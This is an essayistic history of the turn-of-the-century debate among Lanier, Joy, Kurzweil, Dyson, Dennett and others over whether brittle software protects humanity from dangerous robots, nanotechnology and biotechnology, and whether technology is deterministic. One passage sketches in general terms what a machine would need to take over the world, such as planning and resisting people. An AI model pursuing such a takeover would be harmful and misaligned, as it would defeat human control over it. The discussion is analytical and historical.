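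Evolving at nature's pace is not very reassuring either, since Lanier had just pointed out how quickly germs adapt to drugs. Nanobots that depend on people would also obey malicious people as well as kind ones. Lanier acknowledged this with the phrase "for better or for worse", but the harmful uses were what had worried Joy.

Lanier answered Joy's concern about malicious people by calling the maddening faults of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". He expected that redesigning living things or materials would depend on software, so bad software would keep it difficult and expensive. Biologists' databases and models already existed in separate "bubbles", and tired researchers had to carry data between them by hand. He argued that software good enough to make near-immortality cheap would also make terrible biological weapons cheap.

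Brittle software protects only against weapons that are hard to design. A plague aimed at a single race, one of Joy's examples, might well need excellent software, but other dangerous organisms need almost none. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus had unintentionally produced a deadlier strain, which killed even many vaccinated mice.

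Expense would stop the small groups that Joy feared, and to that extent Lanier's argument is a good reply to him. But a government with a large weapons budget could hire more programmers and wait longer.

Lanier also considered what would happen if hardware kept improving for 20 or 30 years while software stayed mediocre. Maintaining the vast number of computers would occupy almost everyone alive, creating what he called "a planet of helpdesks". He joked that capitalism would thereby achieve the socialist dream of full employment. A quarter of a century later, only about one American worker in 30 has a computer occupation, though this figure excludes the time other workers spend installing updates and resetting passwords.

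### Human error or the nature of software

The three outcomes leave out nanobots that write good new software without help, because Lanier thought he had already shown that they were unlikely. Whether he had shown this depends on whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because people make mistakes. Lanier raised this question himself, and wrote that it was the most important question about the future of mankind if the doom forecasts had any credibility.

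If software is brittle because of human error, better methods, or better programmers of some other kind, could fix it, and its protection against the forecast doom would then end without warning. Lanier's argument therefore requires the difficulty to be intrinsic, or at least to last a very long time. Yet he offered only "metaphorical support", and said he had to think like a cybernetic totalist for a moment to provide it. In his metaphor, species are programs, and nature has a software crisis too because evolution has never found a way to make large changes quickly.

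The metaphor conflicts with his argument a few pages earlier that people can invent things evolution cannot, such as the wheel, perhaps because the brain does something Darwin's theory doesn't explain. If so, the slowness of evolution doesn't indicate how fast people can improve software.

Lanier could have cited Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can predict, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running. But engineers only need to check the programs they write, and they can write those to be easier to check. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the seL4 kernel, the central part of an operating system, did what its specification required. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Very reliable software was therefore possible, though Lanier was right that it was expensive.

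His own experience supports the same conclusion. *The Central Metaphor* mentions that the first surgical simulation reached the point where surgeons could usefully test it, but only after 18 years and 5,000 patients. In an earlier essay, *The Frontier Between Us*, Lanier called the rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet a masterpiece, though he thought such beauty was rare in software. Still, the internet was the largest computer system anyone had built, and it had grown from a few machines to millions without collapsing.

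Some of Lanier's statements are much weaker than his conclusion. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome software's problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". That was a fair judgement in 2000, and it is enough to refute anyone who thought that faster chips alone would produce a mind, but it doesn't establish when those achievements might come. He also said that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the last 50 years of software were a guide to the next 50, but he had dropped that condition by the time he discussed nanobots.

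Three years later he had largely changed his diagnosis. Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*, traced brittleness to the founders of computer science, who chose to think of information as pulses travelling down a wire, as in a telegraph. The sender and the receiver must agree exactly on what each pulse means, and programmers then built large programs from parts that relied on thousands of such agreements. If one part departs slightly from an agreement, the whole program may fail.

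Lanier proposed building programs whose parts would recognise patterns in one another instead of sending messages. In the heart and lung example, the lung would detect each heartbeat from the movement of fluid and tissue, much as a doctor might. Its estimates would sometimes be slightly wrong, but small errors would do little harm, and feedback would improve the estimates. Lanier had seen something similar work in software that tracked facial features.

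Lanier stressed that the idea was speculative, and Lewis found that few people had taken it up by 2018. One group of researchers had used it to let a household energy system identify an oven from the way it drew power, without the oven having to transmit its identity.

If Lanier's diagnosis was right, though, brittleness was not inherent in software, and it would protect us only until somebody found a better way to build programs. Lanier was looking for one himself. *Jaron's World* describes a 1984 experiment with the Macintosh programmer Andy Hertzfeld, in which windows on a screen learned to operate one another as a person would. Lanier still hoped to cure brittleness even though he had called it our best protection. Programs that recognise patterns later became common, and some now write software, but his critics in 2000 and 2001, including Kurzweil and Dennett, did not have that evidence.

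### Immortal billionaires and stupid computers

What Lanier called his own version of the "Terror" was about inequality. He expected information technology to let a few people get rich much faster than before, and biotechnology to let them spend that money on their bodies. They might live almost for ever and have children who were more intelligent and beautiful than anyone else's. He feared that by the middle of the century the very rich and everyone else might no longer be recognisable as one species.

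Bad software makes this worse, because it keeps the treatments expensive. Cave noted that it seemed odd for software's flaws to save humanity in one part of the essay and divide it in another. The two claims are consistent, since a high price keeps a technology from most people but not from a few. But if a billionaire can pay enough to overcome bad software, an army can too, so the more seriously we take Lanier's fear of a divided humanity, the less we can rely on bad software to save us.

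The price of a treatment also depends on much more than the software behind it. In 2000, lifesaving HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and hardly anyone in Africa could get them. Campaigners, generic drug makers and foreign donors brought the price in poor countries below $100 in little more than a decade, and millions of people now take the drugs. Lanier based his forecast of inequality on Moore's law and bad code and left out the people who can lower prices, which is what Brown and Duguid meant by tunnel vision.

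His other fear was that people would lower themselves to suit bad programs. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if the judge can't, we should credit the machine with intelligence. Lanier thought the judge might instead have become less intelligent, and that people were failing small versions of this test every day.

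One of Lanier's examples was credit ratings. Americans borrowed money they didn't need to get a higher rating from a simple program, and lenders kept trusting the program while bankruptcies rose in a booming economy. People certainly did change their behaviour to raise their ratings, but the bankruptcies are weaker evidence that the program didn't work, because lenders who can estimate risk may choose to lend to riskier customers.

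Microsoft Word annoyed him more. He wanted to abbreviate "tele-immersion", the name of his project for bringing distant people together in a three-dimensional image, as "tele-i". Word kept capitalizing the "i". Lanier blamed programmers who wanted to believe that computers were turning into creatures and made everyone else put up with the results.

Users had some say in this. Microsoft switched off Word's animated paper clip by default in 2001, after years of complaints. Automatic correction became normal on phones, where people put up with its mistakes because typing on a small screen is slow. They adapted to a flawed program, as Lanier feared, but many also found it useful.

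### Who answers for a machine

Lanier ended by arguing that whatever happens will be the responsibility of "individual people who do specific things", and that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." For example, if a bank refuses a loan because of a computer's rating, someone at the bank decided to follow the rating.

This puts Lanier on Brown and Duguid's side against technological determinism. He accused the totalists of believing in "historical predestination". He also thought that treating technology as autonomous was a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who expect machines to take charge will design and use them accordingly. Brown and Duguid had described the opposite effect, in which a prophecy leads people to prevent what it predicts. A forecast can have either effect, depending on whether people take it as a warning or treat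 the outcome as certain and plan for it.

Lanier was also more interested in society than his argument about software suggests. In *Postscript Re*, a follow-up about Kurzweil, Lanier (2000) recalled a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work, and that each would receive a stipend worth $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. Technology and productivity kept improving, but the forecast failed. Lanier suggested that the reasons might include the public's rejection of nuclear energy, cities' commitment to cars, rising inequality, and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit, most of which would fit Brown and Duguid's argument.

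But the claim about responsibility does not show that people will stay in control. The owners of a dam are responsible if it bursts, but they can't stop the flood. In Kaczynski's scenario of gradual dependence, Lanier could rightly call every handover to the machines an abdication, but people would still end up helpless.

Lanier adds a reason to act early, while refusing is still easy. Brown and Duguid would have left this to institutions, but Lanier looked mainly to programmers. He told Cave that they should take a Hippocratic oath to put the people who use their software ahead of the dream of autonomous machines. Joy had wanted a similar oath for scientists. Lanier's version has the weakness that Brown and Duguid saw in relying on individual conscience, since a company can usually replace a programmer who refuses.

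## Replies to Lanier, 2000–2001

Thirteen people answered Lanier in the Reality Club, the online forum that accompanied his essay. Edge's list of them includes the novelist Bruce Sterling, the Nobel-winning physicist Philip Anderson, and Kevin Kelly, who had sat on Hofstadter's panel that April. George Dyson, a historian of technology, challenged the idea that bad software protects us.

### Dyson's praise of sloppy instructions

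Dyson agreed that the world's code was lousy, but argued that lousy code was "bringing the digital universe to life". He thought this should reassure people who love technology and unsettle people who fear it. McCarty (2000) quotes his comment at length in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*.

Dyson started from a 1956 paper in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. One of von Neumann's answers was voting, in which several components do the same job and the machine follows the majority. With three components that are each wrong once in 100 times, the machine errs only when at least two err together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about one in 3,400. Dyson claimed that good code on bad hardware and bad code on good hardware give the same results.

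Majority voting among redundant components works only if they fail independently. Vacuum tubes mostly do, but three copies of a faulty program make the same mistake at the same moment. The Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance units running the same software, and on its first flight, in June 1996, both shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second of each other. Having separate programmers write each version helps less than expected. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict.

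Dyson's more interesting claim was that crashing programs were pushing software towards "template-based addressing", his term for the way molecules in a cell find each other by shape. A computer normally finds data by a numerical address, so one wrong digit fetches the wrong data. For molecules, an approximate fit is often good enough.

The biologist Thomas Ray had already tried something similar. In 1990 he released an 80-instruction program into Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves with occasional errors. A Tierra program found its next instruction by searching nearby for a matching pattern, so many damaged programs still ran. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Programs that tolerate errors can therefore evolve, at least in a world built for it. But Tierra's programs mostly became shorter and faster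 at copying, because those traits helped them multiply, and they never became anything like intelligent. Windows does not evolve by itself when it crashes, either. It depends on people to decide which faults to fix, much as Lanier said.

In *CODE*, an earlier dialogue, Dyson and Brockman discussed how programs get so large. Dyson said that nobody could engineer something as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch, and that people have to build it from parts they know to work. This is a better answer to Lanier than an appeal to sloppiness, because it explains how programmers get past the size at which any single mistake would ruin the whole program.

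Lanier later moved somewhat closer to Dyson's view when he proposed replacing exact agreements between programs with pattern recognition. Sky Lemon's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development* (January 2003) quoted his warning that without a new approach nobody would write programs bigger than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became. Windows 2000 already had nearly 30 million lines. The Linux kernel alone, which programmers still write in the old way, now has more than 40 million.

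### Impossible or dangerous?

Dennett, one of the two thinkers whose ideas Lanier saw behind cybernetic totalism, asked whether Lanier was warning that the totalists' dream was impossible for deep reasons, or that people should refuse to follow them because they might succeed. He suggested that the best reading of the essay was a middle course, in which the totalists are wrong but people who take them seriously will end up creating something else that is evil.

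That reading fits Lanier's complaints about credit ratings and Microsoft Word, where he thought belief in clever machines was already doing harm. But it makes him a critic of how people used computers at the time. It doesn't explain why the dream would be impossible, so it gives no reason for confidence about robots in 2030.

Dennett found the same tension in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. Dennett thought Weizenbaum's reasoned criticisms had been lost on admirers who knew little about computers and only wanted an ally against them. He warned Lanier about attracting the same admirers. Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, quotes a blunter remark in which Dennett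 told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism".

According to Du Pasquier, Dennett also dismissed the hope of soon achieving physical immortality through cell repair as a foolish fantasy that underestimated the complexity of life. Lanier had asked in his essay what Dennett thought of the most dramatic forecasts, which Lanier believed followed almost inevitably from Dennett's ideas. The immortality forecast, at least, did not follow, and Dennett's reason for rejecting it sounds much like Lanier's. Their argument continued when Edge published Dennett's *The Computational Perspective*, on how the idea of computation had made thinking less mysterious, with another response from Lanier.

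### A "closet Searlean"

Brooks thought Lanier's real objection was about minds. In a comment of 25 September 2000, which Kurzweil later quoted with approval, he called Lanier "a closet Searlean". The philosopher John Searle held that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to rules, and so understands nothing, however well it behaves. In his example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules, and people outside might think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) calls the argument "not so much dead as undead", as philosophers have attacked it since 1980 without ending the debate.

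When Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, Searle was there and objected that robots could never be conscious. Joy still worried, which was reasonable because robots could displace people without being conscious.

Kurzweil said that Lanier, like Searle, simply assumed that a computer could not be as subtle or as conscious as a brain. This criticism is fair about consciousness, since Lanier had admitted that his refusal to give computers moral consideration rested on faith, but not about software, where he had offered evidence. Someone who accepts Searle's view could also still expect very capable robots. Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important, and that no instrument could detect it.

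### Bursts and curves

Lanier was still writing his answers to the Reality Club when he and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta. He claimed in them that fundamental intellectual achievement is not inexorably speeding up, and he defended the claim against Kurzweil's graphs in a postscript of 20 November. He thought that science moved in bursts, that physics had had one around 1900 and the next had yet to come, and that biology was in the middle of one.

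The postscript fills a gap in Lanier's essay, where he had argued that faster chips could not overcome software's problems without unforeseen intellectual achievements. If those achievements come in bursts, extrapolating a curve cannot predict when they will occur. They might be a century away or might arrive next year, so the argument counts against confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

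Lanier also asked whether Kurzweil had chosen data points to fit his curves. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, end with the then-recent failures of Mars probes, and "show" that space exploration was winding down. A dinosaur that noticed animals getting bigger might have predicted descendants as large as the universe.

Kurzweil answered that cheaper computing is always an advantage, whereas greater size may or may not help an animal. He added that every computing technology reaches its limits, but engineers are pushed to find another as those limits approach. Transistors had replaced vacuum tubes this way, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips. His argument explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but it does not show that they will always have a successor to find. It also concerns progress in hardware, which Lanier had largely conceded.

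### "Engineer's pessimism"

Kurzweil's full reply, "One Half of an Argument", appeared in July 2001. He thought Lanier had what a colleague, Lucas Hendrich, called "engineer's pessimism". On this view, people immersed in the difficulties of their current work fail to see where the whole field is heading.

Kurzweil used the human genome as his example. He said that biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and doubted a plan to finish the job in 15 years. At a constant pace, it would take 10,000 years. But if the pace doubles every year, the fraction finished after n years is (2ⁿ − 1)/10,000, which reaches 1 in a little over 13 years. He made the same point about the internet, which he said had tens of thousands of nodes in the mid-1980s. His figure is too high for 1985, when a survey counted about 2,000 host computers. By mid-1995 there were more than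 6 million, so the number grew even faster than the yearly doubling he described.

In both cases people could count progress in known units, stretches of DNA or computers on the network. Nobody could say in 2001 what fraction of an intelligent program existed. Engineers are also often too optimistic. Minsky, Lanier's mentor, knew the difficulties of artificial intelligence as well as anyone, yet he predicted in 1967 that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation.

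### Reliable software and cheap software

Lanier had claimed that it is "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex tasks in a reliable but modifiable way. Kurzweil replied that complex software doesn't have to be brittle. He pointed to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care, and said he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software. He left out the sentence that followed Lanier's claim, in which Lanier said that programmers could approximate this goal at great expense.

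Landing software fits that sentence quite well. Regulators want failures that could crash a plane to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers meet such standards with duplicate systems, a narrowly defined task and years of testing, and they have to test more after every significant change. The result is reliable but expensive and hard to modify. Hospital software had a worse record than Kurzweil suggested. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Its makers had reused code from an older machine, whose mechanical safeguards had hidden the code's faults, and left those safeguards out of the new one.

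Still, Kurzweil's examples add to the evidence that a rich government could pay its way past brittleness.

He was less convincing about lock-in. He asked why the internet kept growing if lock-in was so powerful, but lock-in mainly prevents redesign, and a system can grow enormously around a choice that nobody can replace. Engineers published a new addressing system for the internet in 1998 because the old one was running out of numbers. More than 25 years later, only about half of Google's users connect to Google through the new one.

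Kurzweil also rejected Lanier's complaint that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had 15 years earlier, and invited him to try working on an old one. He blamed such delays on users, who kept wanting their software to do more. Both had a point. Few people would go back to an Apple IIe from 1983, but when the programmer Dan Luu measured the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result in 2017, he found 30 milliseconds on that machine and 100 or more on several modern laptops.

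His best evidence of progress was speech recognition, a field in which he had founded a company. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed its user to train it for three hours. In 2001, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Words per dollar rose from 0.2 to 2,000, a 10,000-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 14 months.

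That is nearly the pace of hardware, but it does not mean programmers had become 10,000 times more productive. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so its price can fall sharply once millions of people want it. Faster computers also made better methods practical. Most importantly, these programs learned the statistics of speech from recordings, so programmers did not have to write a rule for every sound.

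### What the doubling times imply

Kurzweil separately estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power available for a given price doubled every year. He said teams of three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. If that means 3.5 people working for three months instead of 12 working for a year, the work fell from 144 person-months to 10.5. That 14-fold gain amounts to a doubling every six and a half years, close to his estimate of six.

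Over longer periods the gap between the two rates becomes huge:

| Years | Programmers' productivity | Computing power for a given price | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 64 times | 32 |
| 12 | 4 times | 4,096 times | 1,024 |
| 30 | 32 times | 1.07 billion times | 34 million |

Even if hardware doubled only every 18 months, as in Joy's slower version of Moore's law, its gain after 30 years would still be about 33,000 times larger than software's. Kurzweil was right that software was improving exponentially, but on his own figures, software that people write by hand falls further and further behind the hardware it runs on. Holland and Lanier had said something close to this.

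The gap would not matter if an intelligent program were small enough. A job that would have taken 100,000 person-years in 2001 would take about 3,000 in 2031, which a large company could manage. So the important question is how much people would have to write. Kurzweil addressed this by estimating that the human genome contains about 23 million bytes once its repetitions are removed, and that a description of the brain's connections would take about a million times as much.

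A programmer who finishes 500 bytes of code a day and works 250 days a year would need 184 years to write 23 million bytes and 184 million years to write out a brain's connections. A 32-fold rise in productivity would cut the second figure only to 5.75 million years. Bytes are a crude measure of code, but the gap between the two results is so large that this hardly matters. Since nobody is going to write a brain's connections by hand, Kurzweil's forecast depends on people writing something of modest size that develops the rest by itself.

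### Copying the brain and letting programs learn

Kurzweil complained that Lanier had ignored his actual plan, which was to reverse-engineer the brain. He expected detailed models of its several hundred regions within 30 years. Lloyd Watts, a hearing researcher, had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. A speech recogniser that used Watts's models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which Kurzweil said no earlier system had done.

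Watts founded a company, Audience, that used his work in noise-reducing chips, which went into millions of phones. Modeling the rest of the brain has gone much more slowly. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, but a wiring map is not a working model. The fly's brain also has only about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

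Kurzweil also used the brain to answer Lanier's argument about the mathematics of overhead. If most important tasks became hopelessly slow as they grew, he argued, people could not do them either, since the brain's connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits. A person can recognise a face in about half a second, enough time for only about 100 consecutive steps. The brain must therefore do a great deal at once, and Kurzweil thought machines could copy its methods. The brain's performance is good evidence that fast methods exist, but people still had to find them.

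Kurzweil also relied on what he called self-organising methods, such as neural networks. Their designer writes a fairly short program that adjusts a large set of numbers in response to examples. Kurzweil argued that such a system can become more complex without becoming as brittle as software in which a person has written every rule. An error in one of many numbers can have little effect. If 1,000 numbers contribute equally to a result, for example, a 10 percent error in one of them changes the result by 0.01 percent. In 1990 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla had reported that a neural network for reading handwritten digits did not get noticeably worse when they deleted about three-quarters of its adjustable numbers.

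Kurzweil's model for this kind of growth was the genome. It describes processes that start with much randomness, and a child's experience then organises the brain's connections. But a genome needs a living cell to read it, and a short program may still be hard to find. Evolution took billions of years to arrive at those 23 million bytes. Kurzweil said self-organising methods were not an easy short cut, and he agreed with Lanier that a huge evolutionary program would get stuck if simply left to run.

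Kurzweil also corrected the dates Lanier had attributed to him. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match a human brain by 2020 and the software to follow by around 2030. He put the singularity, by which he meant machine intelligence dominating biological intelligence, at perhaps 2040 or 2050.

This part of Kurzweil's reply was the most damaging to Lanier's argument, because it offered a way around brittleness that did not require better programmers. In 2001, however, nobody could say whether a learning system as capable as a person would escape brittleness. Kurzweil acknowledged that these methods could produce behaviour their designers had not predicted. He presented this as a strength, but Joy had good reason to disagree.

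### Fragile software as a reason to worry

Joy had written about fragile software before Lanier did, in the essay that started the dispute. In all his years of designing software and microprocessors, he had "never had the feeling that I was designing an intelligent machine", because the systems were too fragile and too obviously unable to think. Lanier held a similar view. But once Joy believed that computers would have human-level power in about 30 years, his long struggle to build reliable software made him expect the future to go badly, since in his experience people overestimate their ability to design things.

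Joy and Lanier agreed that software was bad but disagreed about the consequences. Lanier argued that bad software would keep people from building the dangerous machines, while Joy expected people to build them anyway and then find that they did not work as intended.

A machine's faults can keep it from taking over the world and still cause a disaster. To take over, it would have to plan, deal with people who resist it, and keep itself supplied and repaired for years, and a serious fault in any of these abilities might stop it. But a program that controls something powerful can cause a disaster by doing the wrong thing just once.

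Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from superintelligent robots, which would be left begging people to reboot them. But bad software often keeps running when it fails. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital missed one of its eight servers during a software update. New orders activated an old, unused function on that server, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The function was the sort of legacy code Lanier complained about, and it ran too fast for anyone to prevent the losses.

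The stakes can be much higher. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Nobody would call that system intelligent, and the protection came from Petrov rather than from the system's faults.

More reliable software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of accidents, because people trust it with more tasks. Suppose a program fails once in 1,000 uses and people use it 1,000 times a year, so they can expect one failure a year. If programmers make it 100 times more reliable and people then use it a million times a year, they can expect ten.

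Joy's argument creates a difficulty for his own forecast. If people overestimate their ability to design things, they may also be wrong to think they can build an intelligent robot by 2030. His forecast requires people to be able to build the robot without being able to control it. This can happen, as it did when Australian researchers who were able to engineer a virus accidentally made mousepox deadlier because they could not predict what the virus would do.

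### Denying the danger

George Gilder and Richard Vigilante doubted that the dangers were feasible at all. Gilder was a technology writer whose 1998 conference had brought Joy, Searle and Kurzweil to the same hotel bar. In March 2001 he and Vigilante attacked Joy in "Stop Everything...It's Techno-Horror!", published in *The American Spectator*, a conservative magazine that Gilder had bought the year before.

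Kurzweil shared their opposition to broad relinquishment, but he objected that denying the dangers did not answer Joy. He had a good case, because Joy would be right about the need to act if even one of the three technologies he described was dangerous. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of proving harmless, the chance that all three were harmless would be only 51 percent (0.8³). Genetics had a less than 80 percent chance, since natural plagues had already killed millions of people and biologists were learning to alter the organisms that cause them.

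Denial also leaves people unprepared if it turns out to be wrong. In his answer to Joy the previous October, Kurzweil had called for ethical guidelines, responsible oversight and work on defences, but nobody would pay for defences against something they believed impossible. Like Brown and Duguid, he took some comfort from the way people had contained computer viruses, though networks are much easier to control than living environments.

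## Was the charge of determinism right? The debate from 2002 to 2015

Brown and Duguid had called Joy's way of thinking technological determinism. The obvious defence is that Joy asked people to give up lines of research, which makes sense only if they have a choice. He ended his essay by writing that whether humanity survives its technologies is "not yet decided".

People who sound like determinists about the path of technology may believe any of these:

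- Nothing anyone does can change the path.
- The path will continue unless people act together to change it.
- People could change it by acting together, but competition makes that unlikely.

Only someone who holds the first belief has no reason to write a warning.

### What Joy thought people could choose

Joy asked whether humanity had already gone too far to alter course and answered, "I don't believe so, but we aren't trying yet". So he thought humanity would stay on this course by default, and that the last chance to change it was approaching. He also thought an arms race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics was "perhaps the greatest risk", because such a race is very hard to end once it begins.

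Some of Joy's passages do sound like strict determinism. He wrote that technical progress can "take on a life of its own", and he quoted Thoreau's remark that the railroad rides upon us. But when he explained how this had happened with the atomic bomb, he talked about people. Oppenheimer's physicists had worked on the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one. They carried on after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought this was probably because of the momentum that had built up. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the bomb fell on Japan because nobody had the courage or foresight to say no, which implies that somebody could have.

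Joy told the story of the arms race in the same way. After the war, Oppenheimer helped write a plan for countries to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The United States proposed a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it. Joy blamed American politics and distrust on both sides. He also regretted that the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists meet to discuss arms control, had started about 15 years too late. Joy therefore included plenty of institutions in his solutions but left them out of his forecast.

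Joy was much closer to determinism about outcomes. His case for relinquishment assumes that society could not live safely with the technology once somebody had invented it. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but Joy was not reassured, and he rejected defensive shields as well. He thought people had a real choice about whether to invent the technology but very little choice about what followed. Brown and Duguid's best evidence, from nuclear reactors and modified crops, concerns what people did with inventions that already existed, so it counts against the deterministic part of Joy's view.

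The futurist Jamais Cascio (2011), in *Not Giving Up*, made a similar complaint about how few choices Joy had left open. About ten years earlier he had debated Joy live on a Seattle public radio station, by telephone from the floor of his apartment. The calls of both men kept dropping. Cascio enjoyed the irony that Joy was predicting all-powerful technologies over one that was more than a century old and still didn't work. (A reader replied that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had certainly been reliable.)

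Cascio thought "Rejectionists" like Joy and "Posthumanists" like Kurzweil both presented change as a force beyond human control, and so both "tell us to give up". In his view, the only choice they might leave us was whether to stop. This is unfair to Joy, who proposed treaties and inspections that would have taken a great deal of effort. But those were all ways to stop, and Joy had little to offer someone who wanted to keep nanotechnology and govern it. Cascio did not offer much either, beyond saying that people and their tools co-evolve and that people remain responsible for the results.

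### Kurzweil and the repeal of capitalism

Kurzweil is harder to defend against the charge of determinism. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he wrote that the pace of technological change had grown at least exponentially since technology began, and even since evolution began on Earth. On this account, the trend has continued through mass extinctions, so legislation is unlikely to stop it.

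Yet the same essay gives a quite different reason. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes Kurzweil as saying that to stop the progression "we would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". Competition is a social arrangement, so if exponential progress depends on it, a single world government that disliked such progress might stop it, whereas progress driven by a law of evolution should continue even under that government. The libertarian writer at Mises Wire took Kurzweil to mean that progress depends on competition, and warned that the repeal of capitalism was well under way.

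Kurzweil was less of a determinist about outcomes. Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes his view that people first feel awe at future technology, then dread, and finally, he hoped, see that they must steer a careful course between its benefits and risks. This view assumes that the outcome is not fixed. His support for bans on particular devices also shows that he thought people could change details of the path.

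Others made the argument from competition without relying on any law of evolution. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More asked Joy how he meant to stop every company, government and hidden group in the world. More pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He argued that six billion people, many of them in need of what the new technologies could provide, were not going to follow Joy's plan, and that forcing them to would mean a "frightening dystopia".

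This is a serious objection to relinquishment, but the nuclear example is weaker than More suggested because imperfect controls have still helped keep most countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### Inevitability and public choice

The political theorist Langdon Winner worried that talk of inevitability undermines democracy. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he had argued that societies often drift into technical change without anyone deciding on it, and then adjust their goals to suit their tools. In "Are Humans Obsolete?" (2002), he turned to writers who expected intelligent machines or redesigned people to succeed humanity. He argued that by calling this future inevitable, these writers avoided asking the public whether it wanted such a future.

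Dotson (2015) wrote in *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society* that the antidemocratic slant of determinism was well recognised, and credited Winner with first analysing its political implications. Dotson extended the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley principle that inventors should be free to try things without asking first.

In April 2003 Winner and Kurzweil both testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, which was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology. Winner suggested that panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, should examine the issues. In the law it passed that November, Congress called for public discussion through means such as citizens' panels and ordered a study that was to cover self-replicating machines. It also authorised about $3.7 billion of spending over four years. Legislators were funding much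 of nanotechnology's development and could have funded less, so the technology was not advancing by itself.

But a claim can be true even if it is bad for democracy. If Congress had refused the money, American research would have slowed, but laboratories in Japan, Europe and China would have carried on. To show that the public could choose whether nanotechnology arrived at all, Winner would have needed a reason to think that other countries would stop too.

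### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised people who skip the question of whether a technology is coming. They begin with "if this ever becomes possible" and move on to consequences that demand attention now, treating a remote possibility as something to prepare for. In one of his examples, people start from the idea that medicine might someday extend life indefinitely and conclude that anyone who objects to the research is complicit in murder.

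His best example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words by concentrating. In 2002 patients could transmit 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, similar progress might let patients communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020.

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 6,000 bits a minute at five letters a word and eight bits a letter. The devices would take more than 600 years to reach that speed if they gained another 38 bits a minute every four years, but less than seven if they became 20 times faster every four years. The record to 2006 fits both calculations, so "a similar rate" is too vague to predict when the devices would match speech.

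Nordmann went further and doubted that the devices would ever lead to speech-like communication of thought. He was too confident. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that brain implants let a woman who had lost intelligible speech communicate at 62 words a minute. The implants detected her attempts to move her mouth rather than her unspoken thoughts. But in 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. They also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a password. It was designed to protect the privacy of thoughts, which Nordmann had listed 18 years earlier among the worries that people were treating as present too early.

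He may still have been right about which technologies deserved attention. He complained that visions of mind reading distracted people from radio tags and "smart environments", which were already being introduced. Few people have brain implants today, while billions carry phones that record where they go.

Nordmann was writing about human enhancement, but his criticism also applies to Joy. He thought that people who denounce an imagined future make it more credible, just as its promoters do. Joy believed Kurzweil's forecast and spent most of his essay on its consequences. But Joy also gave reasons for believing the forecast, including Moore's law and the news about molecular electronics, and he wanted action on research that was already under way. Nordmann accepted that people may examine the visions behind funded research.

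He used climate change as his example of how to take the future seriously. People first checked that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with a debate about the ethics of life under water. The comparison helps where scientists understand the physical process well enough to project it, but nobody had a comparable model for progress in artificial intelligence.

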